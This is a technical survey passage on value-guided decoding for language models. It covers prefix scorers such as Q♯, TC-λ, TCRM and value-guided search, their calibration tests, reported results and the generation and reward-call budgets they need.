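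For the math experiments, the researchers first sampled 16 answers to each training question from the base model alone and dropped the questions where all the answers were right or all were wrong. This inflates the scores on hard questions. If the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the question is kept only when at least one of the 16 answers is right, so about 9% of the answers in the kept sets are correct. The inflation should have little effect on guidance because it raises the scores of competing tokens by a similar factor, which mostly cancels at β = 10.

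Zhou and colleagues prove that the guided text approaches the optimum with enough rounds, provided the network can represent the true reward distribution. For 0/1 rewards, their error bound depends on 1/p but not on β, so it is weakest where the base model seldom succeeds. For other rewards, the bound can grow exponentially with β. It also grows in proportion to the number of possible next tokens, so with a vocabulary of tens of thousands it is too loose to give a useful estimate of how much data a real scorer needs.

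### Q♯ on mathematics

The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024. They tested the models on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and on 500 competition problems from MATH. The controlled decoding baseline used V as its score.

| Test and base model | Accuracy unguided (%) | With V (%) | Q♯ (%) | KL with V | KL with Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
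| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate than V in all four rows, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so each MATH row alone is weak evidence. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer. Q♯'s divergence from the base model was less than half of V's in every row, as the analysis of the two rules predicts. As β increased, the divergence with V rose quickly, and the guided model eventually became less accurate than the base model.

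An ablation tested the design on held-out training questions.

| Version of Q♯ | GSM8K, Llama 3 (%) | MATH, Llama 3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one prefix per response | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| One output for every vocabulary token | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Default, one round of data | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Default, two rounds of data | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Squared error and cross-entropy are minimized by the same prediction when the reward is 0 or 1, so the gap between them reflects how well a finite network fits the data. Using every prefix after the switch added 1.8 to 2.9 points, although prefixes of the same response share a label and are not independent. The version with one output per vocabulary token did worse, which agrees with the VAS experiments. Collecting a second round of data with the guided model added about 1 point, and further rounds gave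 no major gain.

### Soft values from two language models

Fine-tuning offers a route to soft values without a scorer. Suppose a developer has tuned a copy of the base model on the reward and it has reached the optimum π*. The formula for π*(prefix) then rearranges to

(1/β) × log(π*(prefix) / π0(prefix)) = soft(prefix) − soft(prompt)

In the example with β = 2, the tuned model writes B with probability 0.358 and the base model with probability 0.200. Half the logarithm of their ratio is 0.291, which equals 0.878 − 0.587, the soft value of B minus the soft value of the start. For a longer prefix, the decoder adds up the log-ratios of the prefix's tokens and halves the sum.

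*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this log-ratio from a pair of small models to guide a larger one. It drops the term for the prompt and treats the log-ratio as the value. This doesn't affect comparisons between continuations of one prompt, because the missing term is the same for all of them. It would affect comparisons between prompts, since the log-ratio at the start of every response is 0, however promising the prompt is. On a summarisation task, the method raised the average reward of Llama3-8B from 1.89 to 2.19, but it also uses a tree search, so the gain isn't due to the values alone.

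Errors in the tuned model carry over to the log-ratio, and tuning may have stopped before reaching the optimum. The log-ratio also applies only to the β used in tuning. Doubling the log-ratios from the example to imitate β = 4 makes the guided rule choose B with probability 0.554, but the correct soft rule for β = 4 chooses it with probability 0.417. Q♯ avoids this problem because it can recalculate the soft value for the new β.

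### Implicit language Q-learning

Implicit language Q-learning, which Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022, is instead meant to learn the best behaviour supported by a fixed collection of texts with rewards, even if the base model would rarely write that way. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* identifies this reliance on existing data as the main difference from VAS, which samples new text and scores it.

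The method estimates the value of a prefix with expectile regression, which weights squared error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 the estimate approaches the highest value in the data. If the data in the two-token example come from the base model, τ = 0.9 gives A a value of 0.75 and B 0.96.

These values are close to the average rewards of guided text. For example, the average reward under the guided rule after A is exactly 0.75 when β = log 9 ≈ 2.2. A soft value also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, but an expectile doesn't.

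This matters most when the base model didn't write the training data. Suppose that after the prefix A, one token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Half of the human texts that begin with A continue with that token, but the base model produces it only once in 1,000 tries. Implicit language Q-learning with τ = 0.9 gives A a value of 0.9, while A's soft value at β = 2 is 0.003.

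## How accurate the scores are early in a response

A prefix scorer's early predictions are usually far from the final reward. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the rest of the response hasn't been generated yet. In the two-token example, V(start) is 0.35, but every finished response earns 0 or 1, so even the correct score is off by 0.35 or 0.65. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between the score and the average reward that follows. A scorer that gives the start 0.55 is miscalibrated, because the average reward over 1,000 rollouts is about 0.35.

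### Unavoidable error and miscalibration

The usual measure, squared error against the final reward, adds the variance of the rewards to the squared gap between the score and V, as in the CD-FUDGE loss. The table shows the average squared error for three scorers in the two-token example.

| Scorer | Before the first token | After one token | Finished response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2275 | 0.1875 | 0 |
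| 0.2 too high everywhere | 0.2675 | 0.2275 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 for every prefix | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

After one token, the scorer that is 0.2 too high has the same error as the one that always outputs 0.35. The guided next-token rule still works perfectly with the first scorer, because the constant offset cancels, but the second scorer has no effect on the choice of token.

The problem is worse in long text. Suppose the average reward is still 0.35 but a response has 200 tokens, each of which removes an equal share of the uncertainty about the reward. After the first token, an exact scorer's error would be only 0.5% lower than that of a scorer that always outputs 0.35. Overall validation error is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a scorer's first few scores are. This may partly explain why, in the value augmented sampling ablation, the reward of the guided text changed by a larger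 percentage than the scorer's error.

Strict calibration means the score equals the average reward at every prefix. Most measurements check something weaker. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by size and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean outcome in each bin. The scorer that always outputs 0.35 has an ECE of 0 on unfinished prefixes because their average reward is also 0.35. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that binned measures can reward this kind of collapse to a single score. They also note that the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability, usually stays above 0 even when calibration is perfect.

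How much calibration a decoder needs depends on how it uses the scores. Park and colleagues point out that ranking candidates needs none, because any increasing transformation of the true probabilities preserves the order. Blockwise control therefore needs no calibration, since it only keeps the highest-scoring block. The guided next-token rule also needs correct differences between scores. For example, a scorer that output the square root of V would still rank B above A, but at β = 4 the rule would give B a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.65.

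### Four tests

Researchers use four main tests of a scorer's accuracy:

- **Fresh completions.** Sample several new completions from one prefix and compare their average reward with the score.
- **Bias by position.** Average the score minus the final reward over many responses, separately at each position. The result should be 0 everywhere.
- **Error by position.** Average the squared difference at each position. It should fall as the response gets longer.
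- **Correlation with the residual.** The residual is the final reward minus the score. If it correlates with the score, rescaling the scores would improve them.

For a single prefix, sampling new completions is the only way to tell whether the score is miscalibrated or the outcome is still undecided. The other tests need only one finished response per prefix, so they can use existing data, but they work only on averages over many prefixes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that labeling a prefix with the outcome of its response records whether one continuation succeeded, not whether every step so far was correct.

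The correlation test detects scores that are too close together. Suppose a scorer gives A 0.30 and B 0.55. Its average score over base-model responses is 0.35, the same as the average reward, so it has no overall bias. But the average residual is −0.05 after A and +0.20 after B, so the residual rises with the score. The gap between the two scores is 0.25, half the true gap of 0.50, and the guided rule would need twice the β to compensate.

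### What fresh completions have revealed

To test process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, Park and colleagues sampled solutions to math problems from six language models. They cut each solution after every step, sampled new completions from each cut, and counted how many were correct. The table shows the ECE of one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on three of the language models. AIME24-25 contains competition problems from 2024 and 2025 that are harder than those in MATH500.

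| Language model | MATH500, original | MATH500, refitted | AIME24-25, original | AIME24-25, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high, especially on hard problems and for weak models. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model writes the rest of the response, and the process reward model doesn't receive that information. They replaced its output layer with one that predicts several percentiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, and trained only that layer on fresh completions. This worked better than adjusting all the scores with one formula, because the size of the error varied between problems and steps.

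The lowest ECE in the table, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is weak evidence that the scorer is accurate. The model solves only 0.42% of the problems, so a scorer that always output 0 would also have an ECE of about 0.004.

*VinePPO* (2024) tested the value network that PPO trains alongside a language model by comparing its prediction at each reasoning step with the average result of 256 completions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the average, and the share of correct predictions rose to 65% during training. The test is slightly too strict because the average is itself an estimate. At a prefix with an even chance of success, its standard error is 0.031, so an exact scorer would fail about one time in nine.

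The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the value network gave the best one the highest score. The network did little better than chance for most of training. This test resembles guided decoding more closely than the others, because in both, the candidates share a prefix and may differ only slightly in value.

The network's error also grew as the reasoning progressed. Error against single outcomes normally falls along a response because less remains undecided, but error against V need not fall. Later prefixes are more varied, which may make them harder for a network to score. A scorer for a frozen base model should be easier to train than PPO's value network.

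*TPPO* (2026) samples fresh completions from points at fixed fractions of a response's length and averages their rewards. It then compares the change in average reward between two points with the change in the value network's prediction. Comparing changes removes any constant offset, as the guided rule does. But the points can be many tokens apart, so the comparison doesn't show whether the predicted change at each token has the right sign.

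### TC-λ: consistency for yes-or-no outcomes

In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues start from the one-step identity, which the predictions of any calibrated classifier must satisfy. Satisfying the identity doesn't make a classifier calibrated, since a constant scorer satisfies it at every unfinished prefix. Their loss, TC-λ, therefore combines the identity with the real label at the end of the text.

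The target for the complete text is its label. Earlier targets follow the same backward recursion as the TD(λ) target in value augmented sampling, except that TC-λ blends in the classifier's score for the complete text.

For a yes-or-no label, the loss at each prefix is the cross-entropy

−[target × log S + (1 − target) × log(1 − S)]

The trainer treats the targets as constants when computing the gradient.

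In a three-token example with label 1 and λ = 0.95, the classifier's scores are 0.40 after one token, 0.60 after two and 0.90 after three. The target is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.995 after two tokens and 0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.975 after one.

#### Why consistency might save data

Maystre and colleagues explain the benefit with an artificial process that has several layers of W states each. From any state, the process moves to a random state in the next layer, and after the last layer it ends in 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to use N observed sequences to estimate the chance of ending in 1 from a given state in the first layer.

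The direct method, which corresponds to inherited labels, counts only the sequences that began in that state. With W = 10 and N = 200, about 20 sequences began there, so the standard error is 0.11. The indirect method, which corresponds to λ = 0, estimates how often each state leads to each of the next ones, then works backwards from the end. Maystre and colleagues prove that, as N grows, its expected squared error becomes W times smaller than the direct method's. For W = 10, that would cut the standard error to about 0.035.

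The indirect method has an advantage when sequences that began in different states later pass through the same ones, because they then share evidence. In text, different prefixes of the same length can never lead to the same later prefix, because each one contains all its earlier tokens. If a scorer stored a separate number for every prefix, the two methods would therefore give identical estimates, as they do for the start of the two-token example.

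In text, then, any gain must come from the network giving similar prefixes similar scores. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly apply to language models but believe the intuition behind it is still useful.

#### Results on partial text

They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify medical abstracts (OHSUMED), newsgroup posts, film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG-NEWS). The table shows percent accuracy averaged over 10 training runs.

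| Dataset | Inherited labels, 4 tokens | TC-λ, 4 tokens | Inherited labels, 16 tokens | TC-λ, 16 tokens | Inherited labels, full text | TC-λ, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 30.5 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 27.7 | 33.4 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | 63.5 | 64.7 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| AG-NEWS | 80.0 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

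TC-λ was more accurate on every partial text, by 0.4 to 5.7 points. On OHSUMED, a classifier trained with inherited labels had to be about 10 times larger to match it. A classifier trained only on the last token, as an ordinary reward model is, was 16.7% accurate on OHSUMED after four tokens, barely above the 16.0% from always guessing the most common class.

Low accuracy after four tokens is partly unavoidable, because half the film reviews are positive and the first four tokens often don't show whether a given review is. The log-likelihood of the true label is more useful than accuracy for judging predicted probabilities, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. TC-λ also did better on that measure at almost every length.

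λ = 1 was never the best setting. For full texts, the best values were between 0.8 and 0.98, close to the range used in value augmented sampling. Maystre and colleagues chose λ and the other training settings for accuracy on full texts, so the results on short prefixes may not be the best the method can do.

#### Checking solutions after a few tokens

Maystre and colleagues' second experiment is closer to guided decoding. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a second copy of the model was trained to predict whether a solution would be correct. After 8 tokens, the TC-λ version distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones almost 70% of the time, significantly better than the version trained with inherited labels.

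To save computation, they then sampled the first 10 tokens of 2N solutions, kept the N with the highest scores, finished those and chose the best. This used 23% to 33% fewer tokens than competing methods for the same accuracy. The scores were therefore useful very early, at least for ranking solutions to the same problem.

These scores aren't prefix values, though, because the training data contained exactly one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. This balancing keeps the order of the scores within each problem but changes the differences between them, as it did for A and B in the two-token example.

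### Temporally coherent reward modeling

Nikulkov applies the same idea to preference pairs. Temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM) keeps the ordinary preference loss on the last token and adds two terms for each response. Let S(t) be the model's output after token t, and let the response have T tokens:

- **Lookahead:** the sum over unfinished prefixes of (S(t) − S(T))²
- **Smoothness:** the sum over unfinished prefixes of (S(t) − S(t+1))²

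The trainer treats the later score in each bracket as a constant. This makes the lookahead term the Monte Carlo loss, with the model's own final score in place of the reward, and the smoothness term the one-token bootstrapped loss. Nikulkov proves that each loss is lowest when the score equals the average final score. For the smoothness term, the proof requires the trainer to work back from the end one step at a time.

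Without the fixed targets, the smoothness term would shrink the differences between scores. Each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the average next score. In the two-token example, A would score 0.30 and B 0.55, the scores that failed the correlation test above.

In the main experiments, the smoothness term has a weight of 0.1 and the lookahead term 0.01. For a single prefix, minimising their weighted sum is the same as training on a target made of 91% of the next score and 9% of the final one. The final score keeps its 9% weight however early the prefix is, whereas with λ = 0.95 in value augmented sampling, the reward's weight is almost 0 when 200 tokens remain.

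#### Accuracy halfway through

Nikulkov trained the models on 90% of the preference pairs in Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K and tested them on the rest. In each test, a model scores the first halves of two responses and is correct if it gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also includes the researchers' adaptation of TC-λ to preference data and ImplicitPRM, which scores text by the log-ratio between a preference-tuned model and a reference model.

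| Starting model | Ordinary, halfway (%) | ImplicitPRM, halfway (%) | TC-λ, halfway (%) | TCRM, halfway (%) | Ordinary, full (%) | TCRM, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
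| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | – | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM raised accuracy halfway through a response from 51.1% to 84.7% and left accuracy on full responses almost unchanged. Small models gained much less, and ImplicitPRM beat TCRM on three of the four smallest, though ImplicitPRM was less accurate on full responses at every size. The smaller gains matter for guided decoding because developers prefer small scorers, which have to run on every candidate token.

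The test gives little evidence about accuracy in the first few tokens. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, so the halfway point may come after hundreds of tokens. The halfway point also depends on the length of the finished response, which is unknown during decoding. The two half-responses usually differ in length, so a model could do well partly by using length as a cue. Length can't help it choose the next token, because every candidate extends the response by one token.

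#### The weights of the two terms

With Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov also trained models with only one of the added terms.

| Added term | Weight | Halfway accuracy (%) | Full accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4 | 92.6 |
| Smoothness | 0.1 | 61.1 | 92.4 |
| Smoothness | 3 | 82.1 | 91.5 |
| Smoothness | 10 | 76.7 | 87.3 |
| Lookahead | 0.01 | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| Lookahead | 0.03 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
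| Lookahead | 0.1 | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| Lookahead | 1 | 68.4 | 72.8 |

Either the smoothness or lookahead term alone can raise halfway accuracy above 80%, but too much weight makes the final score worse, and the targets depend on that score. The main run used both terms, with weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead, and did better than either term alone at any weight in the ablation with fixed targets. The baseline's halfway accuracy was 51.1% in the main experiment and 53.4% in the ablation, so differences of a couple of points may be noise.

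Nikulkov writes that letting gradients flow through the lookahead target damages final accuracy faster, but the tables show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the target fixed and 90.8% with gradients flowing through it. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8% and 83.8%, respectively. Either the table labels are swapped or the reason for fixing the target doesn't hold in this test.

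Nikulkov also measures the average squared gap between each intermediate score and the final one, and considers low values the strongest evidence that the scores approximate average final rewards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 13.62 for the ordinary model and 1.22 for TCRM. But a model can also reduce the gap by making all its scores smaller. With the lookahead weight at 1, the gap fell to 0.23 even though accuracy on full responses dropped to 72.8%.

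#### Other datasets and other uses

In the cross-dataset test, Nikulkov trained and evaluated models on three preference datasets: Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH), Skywork and UltraFeedback. The table gives TCRM's percentage accuracy halfway through a response, with its accuracy on full responses in brackets.

| Evaluated on | Trained on HH | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
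|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 66.1 (72.5) | 58.0 (62.6) | 54.5 (56.5) |
| Skywork | 66.5 (73.4) | 84.6 (92.1) | 71.4 (83.1) |
| UltraFeedback | 66.7 (72.4) | 71.1 (75.4) | 76.1 (81.9) |

Ordinary reward models were between 48.9% and 53.8% accurate halfway through a response in all nine combinations. Changing the dataset reduced TCRM's accuracy about as much halfway through as at the end. On Skywork, for example, the model trained on HH was less accurate than the one trained on Skywork by 18 points halfway through and 19 points on full responses. Nikulkov concludes that the intermediate scores generalise about as well as the final ones. The prompts, writers and human preferences all changed together in this test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a different model continuing the same prefix.

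On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of full responses, TCRM raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 47.4 to 53.2 but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 72.2 to 71.1. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, TCRM trained on math data had an average F1 score of 44.9, slightly above ImplicitPRM's 43.2. The best model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3. TCRM trained on the general Skywork data scored only 23.7, so its ability to locate errors depends heavily on the training data.

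Nikulkov also used TCRM as the value model in PPO without training it further. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced peak GPU memory by 27%, the time per training step by 19% and the final model's KL divergence by 26%, with similar reward scores. In a separate run, the value model was a small trainable adapter on a frozen TCRM. A judge model rated that run's responses better 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's better 34.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

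This is weak evidence that the frozen scores were accurate. Nikulkov set PPO's own λ to 1, and *TPPO* shows that the signal for each token is then the final reward minus the value of the prefix. Errors in the value therefore add noise to the updates but no bias, so they do less harm than in guided decoding.

### The calibration tests of TCRM

Nikulkov ran the bias, error and correlation tests on TCRM's scores for Skywork responses, dividing each response into 100 parts by position and reporting results for preferred and rejected responses separately.

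Early in a response, the model underrated the preferred responses and overrated the rejected ones, and both gaps shrank as the response went on. An exact scorer would show the same pattern, because sorting responses by outcome separates those that turned out better than expected from those that turned out worse. In the two-token example, exact scores underrate the responses that earn 1 by 0.65 at the start and by 0.54 after the first token. They overrate the responses that earn 0 by 0.35 and then by 0.29. The gaps cancel at both positions when weighted by how common each group is, so a test of calibration would have to pool the two groups.

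Squared error fell steadily with position in the response. For rejected responses, it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Nikulkov explains that the model detects some errors early but can confirm only later that a correct answer never arrives. The error didn't reach 0 just before the end because the end-of-sequence token often changes the score sharply. Until that token, the response could still continue and add something right or wrong. Error would also fall with position for an exact scorer, but it would do so for many inexact scorers too.

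In the correlation test, the residual was positively correlated with the score, so higher scores tended to be too low and lower ones too high. Nikulkov takes this to mean that the model isn't using all the information in the prefix, and concludes that its outputs only approximate average final rewards. Splitting the responses by outcome is unlikely to explain the positive correlation, because it tends to make the correlation more negative. Among responses that all earned 1, for example, the residual is 1 minus the score, which falls as the score rises.

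A larger β would fix the guidance if the scores were too close together by the same factor at every position. But if that factor changes with position, a β that suits the middle of a response would be wrong at the start.

All three tests compare intermediate scores with the model's final score, so they can't detect errors in the final score. Each prefix also has only one continuation, from whichever person or model wrote that response in the dataset. The scores could pass every test and still be wrong for a particular base model.

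### Prefixes that guidance produces

None of these tests used text written under guidance, which is their largest omission. Guided decoding favours tokens with high scores, so it tends to select tokens whose scores are too high by mistake. A scorer can therefore be accurate on average over the base model's text and still overrate the prefixes that guidance reaches.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that this is the main weakness of scorers trained only on the base model's samples. Their method first trains the scorer on four sampled responses per prompt, labelling each prefix with the final reward of its response. It then generates new responses with the guided model, labels their prefixes the same way and trains the scorer again.

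When a search kept the highest-scoring blocks of text, the average reward on dialogue was about 2.8 after one round of training, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round raised the average reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. A separate test on summaries used the scores to adjust token probabilities. In that test, reward fell for FUDGE and value augmented sampling once the KL divergence exceeded 0.4, while reward for the retrained scorer kept rising and reached about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8.

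This result could mean that the older scorers were inaccurate on unfamiliar prefixes, but there are other explanations. Even exact prefix values can lose reward when β is large, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of a safe opening that always earns 0.1. Retraining also changes the scorer's training target, because the guided model now writes the continuations as well as the prefixes. In the two-token example with β = 2, the scorer would learn 0.71 for A and 0.96 for B instead of 0.25 and 0.75, which halves the gap between them. Liu and colleagues' higher rewards could therefore come from better accuracy on guided prefixes, the different target, or both.

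A researcher could separate these effects by letting the guided model write the first part of a response, having the base model finish it many times, and comparing the average reward with the score. Q♯ collects its training data in nearly the same way, but with one completion for each guided opening. Running this comparison on a few hundred openings, with several lengths and values of β, would show how far a scorer's accuracy drops under guidance.

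## How much generated text and how many reward calls each method needs

Sampling completions from a prefix is the most direct way to estimate its value, but it requires generating far more text than labelling every prefix of one response. The figures below give the number of tokens a language model has to generate and the number of finished responses a reward model has to score, assuming 10,000 prompts and 200-token responses.

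### One budget, three recipes

| Recipe | Generated tokens | Reward calls | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout per prompt | 2 million | 10,000 | 2 million prefixes, each with one outcome |
| CD-Q on 10,000 existing responses | None | 10,000, or none if someone has already scored them | 2 million prefixes |
| Ten completions from each of ten prefixes | 110 million | 1 million | 100,000 prefixes, each with the mean of ten outcomes |

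CD-FUDGE and value augmented sampling can train on one rollout per prompt, and they differ only in the targets they compute from the same text. One rollout per prompt may be too few, since value augmented sampling was still improving at 96,000 responses.

In the third recipe, the trainer cuts a response after 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 180 tokens, so the completions are 200, 180, 160 and so on down to 20 tokens long. One completion from each cut takes 1,100 tokens, so ten from each take 11,000 tokens per prompt. The prefixes require no extra generation, because they can come from one of the ten responses written from the prompt alone.

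CD-Q needs no new text, but the base model has to process all 2 million tokens to supply the probabilities in the targets. Mudgal and colleagues point out that the trainer therefore needs on-demand access to the base model. Saving the probabilities in advance is awkward because 2 million positions with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produce 100 billion numbers, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

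Reward calls add computation, because a reward model processes the whole response. One million calls on 200-token responses require processing 200 million tokens, nearly twice as many as the recipe generates. Processing a finished response is faster than generating it, because a transformer can process all its tokens in parallel. If people supply the labels at one minute each, 10,000 labels take about 170 hours and 1 million take about 17,000 hours.

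Even the training recipe that uses the most generated text needs little compared with running rollouts at generation time. The earlier estimate of 600,000 rollouts to guide a single 200-token response comes to about 60 million tokens, so the recipe's 110 million tokens would be enough to guide fewer than two responses. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid training, but this is practical only because they sample continuations for a few partial responses and look a limited distance ahead.

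### What the extra completions buy

At a prefix with a value of 0.35, the standard deviation is 0.48 for a single 0/1 outcome and 0.15 for the mean of ten independent outcomes. Under squared error, training the scorer on that mean moves it in the same direction as training on the ten outcomes separately, so sampling more completions per prefix only reduces the noise.

The same 110 million tokens could instead make up 55 full responses to each prompt, with 550,000 reward calls. That would reduce the standard error of the prompt's estimated value from 0.15 to 0.06. Later in the response, the 55 responses would give one outcome for each of 55 different prefixes, whereas the third recipe gives ten outcomes for a single prefix. If the network gives similar prefixes similar scores, the 55 prefixes are probably better training data, because they cover more text and their noise still averages out.

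Branching is more useful when the trainer wants labels for particular prefixes. Full rollouts from the base model rarely contain the prefixes that guidance produces, so Q♯ branches from guided prefixes.

### Why 2 million prefixes are not 2 million examples

All 200 prefixes of a response are labelled with the same reward. If that reward is 1, the target is too high for every prefix whose true value is below 1, and all of these errors come from the same lucky outcome. The 2 million labelled prefixes therefore contain only 10,000 independent outcomes.

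The average of all the labels has a standard error of 0.0048, the same as for 10,000 rewards. Treating the prefixes as independent would give 0.0003, which is 14 times too small.

The overlap is strongest between neighbouring prefixes. Suppose again that each of the 200 tokens removes an equal share of the uncertainty about the reward. The error in a target is the reward minus the prefix's true value. The table shows the correlation between the error at the prompt and the error later in the same response.

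| Tokens written | Correlation with the error at the prompt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 180 | 0.32 |

Training on every prefix still helps, as Q♯'s ablation found, because the scorer has to learn what text looks like at every length. But adding prefixes can't replace adding responses, because errors on prefixes of the same response all push the network the same way. A trainer should also hold out whole prompts for validation. If prefixes of one response appear in both the training and validation sets, the scorer can do well on validation by recognising the response.

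### What bootstrapping trades for less noise

Bootstrapping reduces the noise without generating more text. In the two-token example, the score after one sampled token is as precise a target for the start as the mean of nearly six rollouts.

That holds only if the scores for A and B are correct. Overrating A by 0.10 makes the target 0.08 too high, and unlike the noise in Monte Carlo targets, this error doesn't average out. The bootstrapped estimate has lower expected squared error than the Monte Carlo estimate only up to about 31 rollouts.

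The bias can shrink as the scorer learns more about A, so the crossover point can move. Still, bootstrapping helps most when generated text or reward calls are scarce.

### Value-guided search: 56 completions per problem

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. Earlier methods often sampled completions from every step of a solution, using line breaks to mark where steps end. Wang and colleagues note that one reasoning response typically contains hundreds of line breaks. They instead sampled completions from four random points in each solution, which doesn't require defining a step.

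They collected the data as follows:

1. They started with 94,000 math problems and kept about 50,000 whose answers a program could check reliably.
2. Four DeepSeek models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, supplied 14 solutions per problem.
3. They cut each solution at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote one new completion from each cut. This gave 56 completions per problem, or 2.8 million in total.
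4. A program labelled each completion correct, incorrect or unfinished. Unfinished completions were those that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.
5. They dropped the roughly 10% of problems with no correct completion, which left 45,000 problems and 2.5 million completions.

The four models supply varied openings, but one model writes every completion, so all the labels describe the same model's behaviour. The value model starts as a copy of that model, with a new output layer that predicts the three labels. The prefix value is the predicted probability of "correct".

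#### Where the cuts fall

Wang and colleagues say they chose more cuts at early positions, where prediction is harder, but their printed formula favors later ones. It makes the probability of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, so only 35% of cuts fall in the first half of a solution and the average cut falls 60% of the way through.

The token counts match the formula. Completions make up 14.4 billion of the 35.7 billion tokens in each pass over the data, or about 40%. That is the expected share if the cuts fell 60% of the way through on average and the new completions were about as long as the text they replaced. The value model was therefore probably trained on fewer early prefixes than its designers intended.

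With 10,000 prompts and 200-token responses, generating 14 solutions takes 2,800 tokens per prompt, and generating 56 completions of 80 tokens takes another 4,480. The total is 73 million generated tokens and 560,000 answer checks. The checks take little compute here because a program compares each answer with a known solution. If a language model judged the answers instead, the checks could take more compute than generating the text.

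#### What the dropped problems do to the values

Dropping problems with no correct completion raises the measured success rates on the hardest ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the completions are independent, 56 attempts include at least one success 43% of the time, and the average success rate in those sets is 2.3%. At a true rate of 5%, the average rises only to 5.3%, compared with about 9% under Q♯'s filter with 16 attempts. Extra completions reduce this distortion as well as the noise.

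#### What the data bought

Training took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 3,100 GPU-hours, not counting text generation. Wang and colleagues then used the scorer to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four high-school math competitions. The search sampled blocks of 4,096 tokens and continued from the higher-scoring ones.

| Method, with 256 generations per problem | Average accuracy (%) |
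|---|---|
| Majority vote, no scorer | 39.7 |
| Vote weighted by the scores of finished responses | 43.2 |
| Search guided by an ordinary reward model, then a weighted vote | 42.3 |
| Search guided by the value model, then a weighted vote | 45.7 |

More than half of the 6-point gain came from scoring finished responses. Scoring unfinished ones added another 2.5 points. The standard deviations of the two results were 1.0 and 1.4. In a separate ablation, choosing blocks by value beat choosing them at random.

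The ordinary reward model learned from about 122,000 pairs drawn from the same 2.5 million completions. These pairs include at most a tenth of the completions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training at every token.

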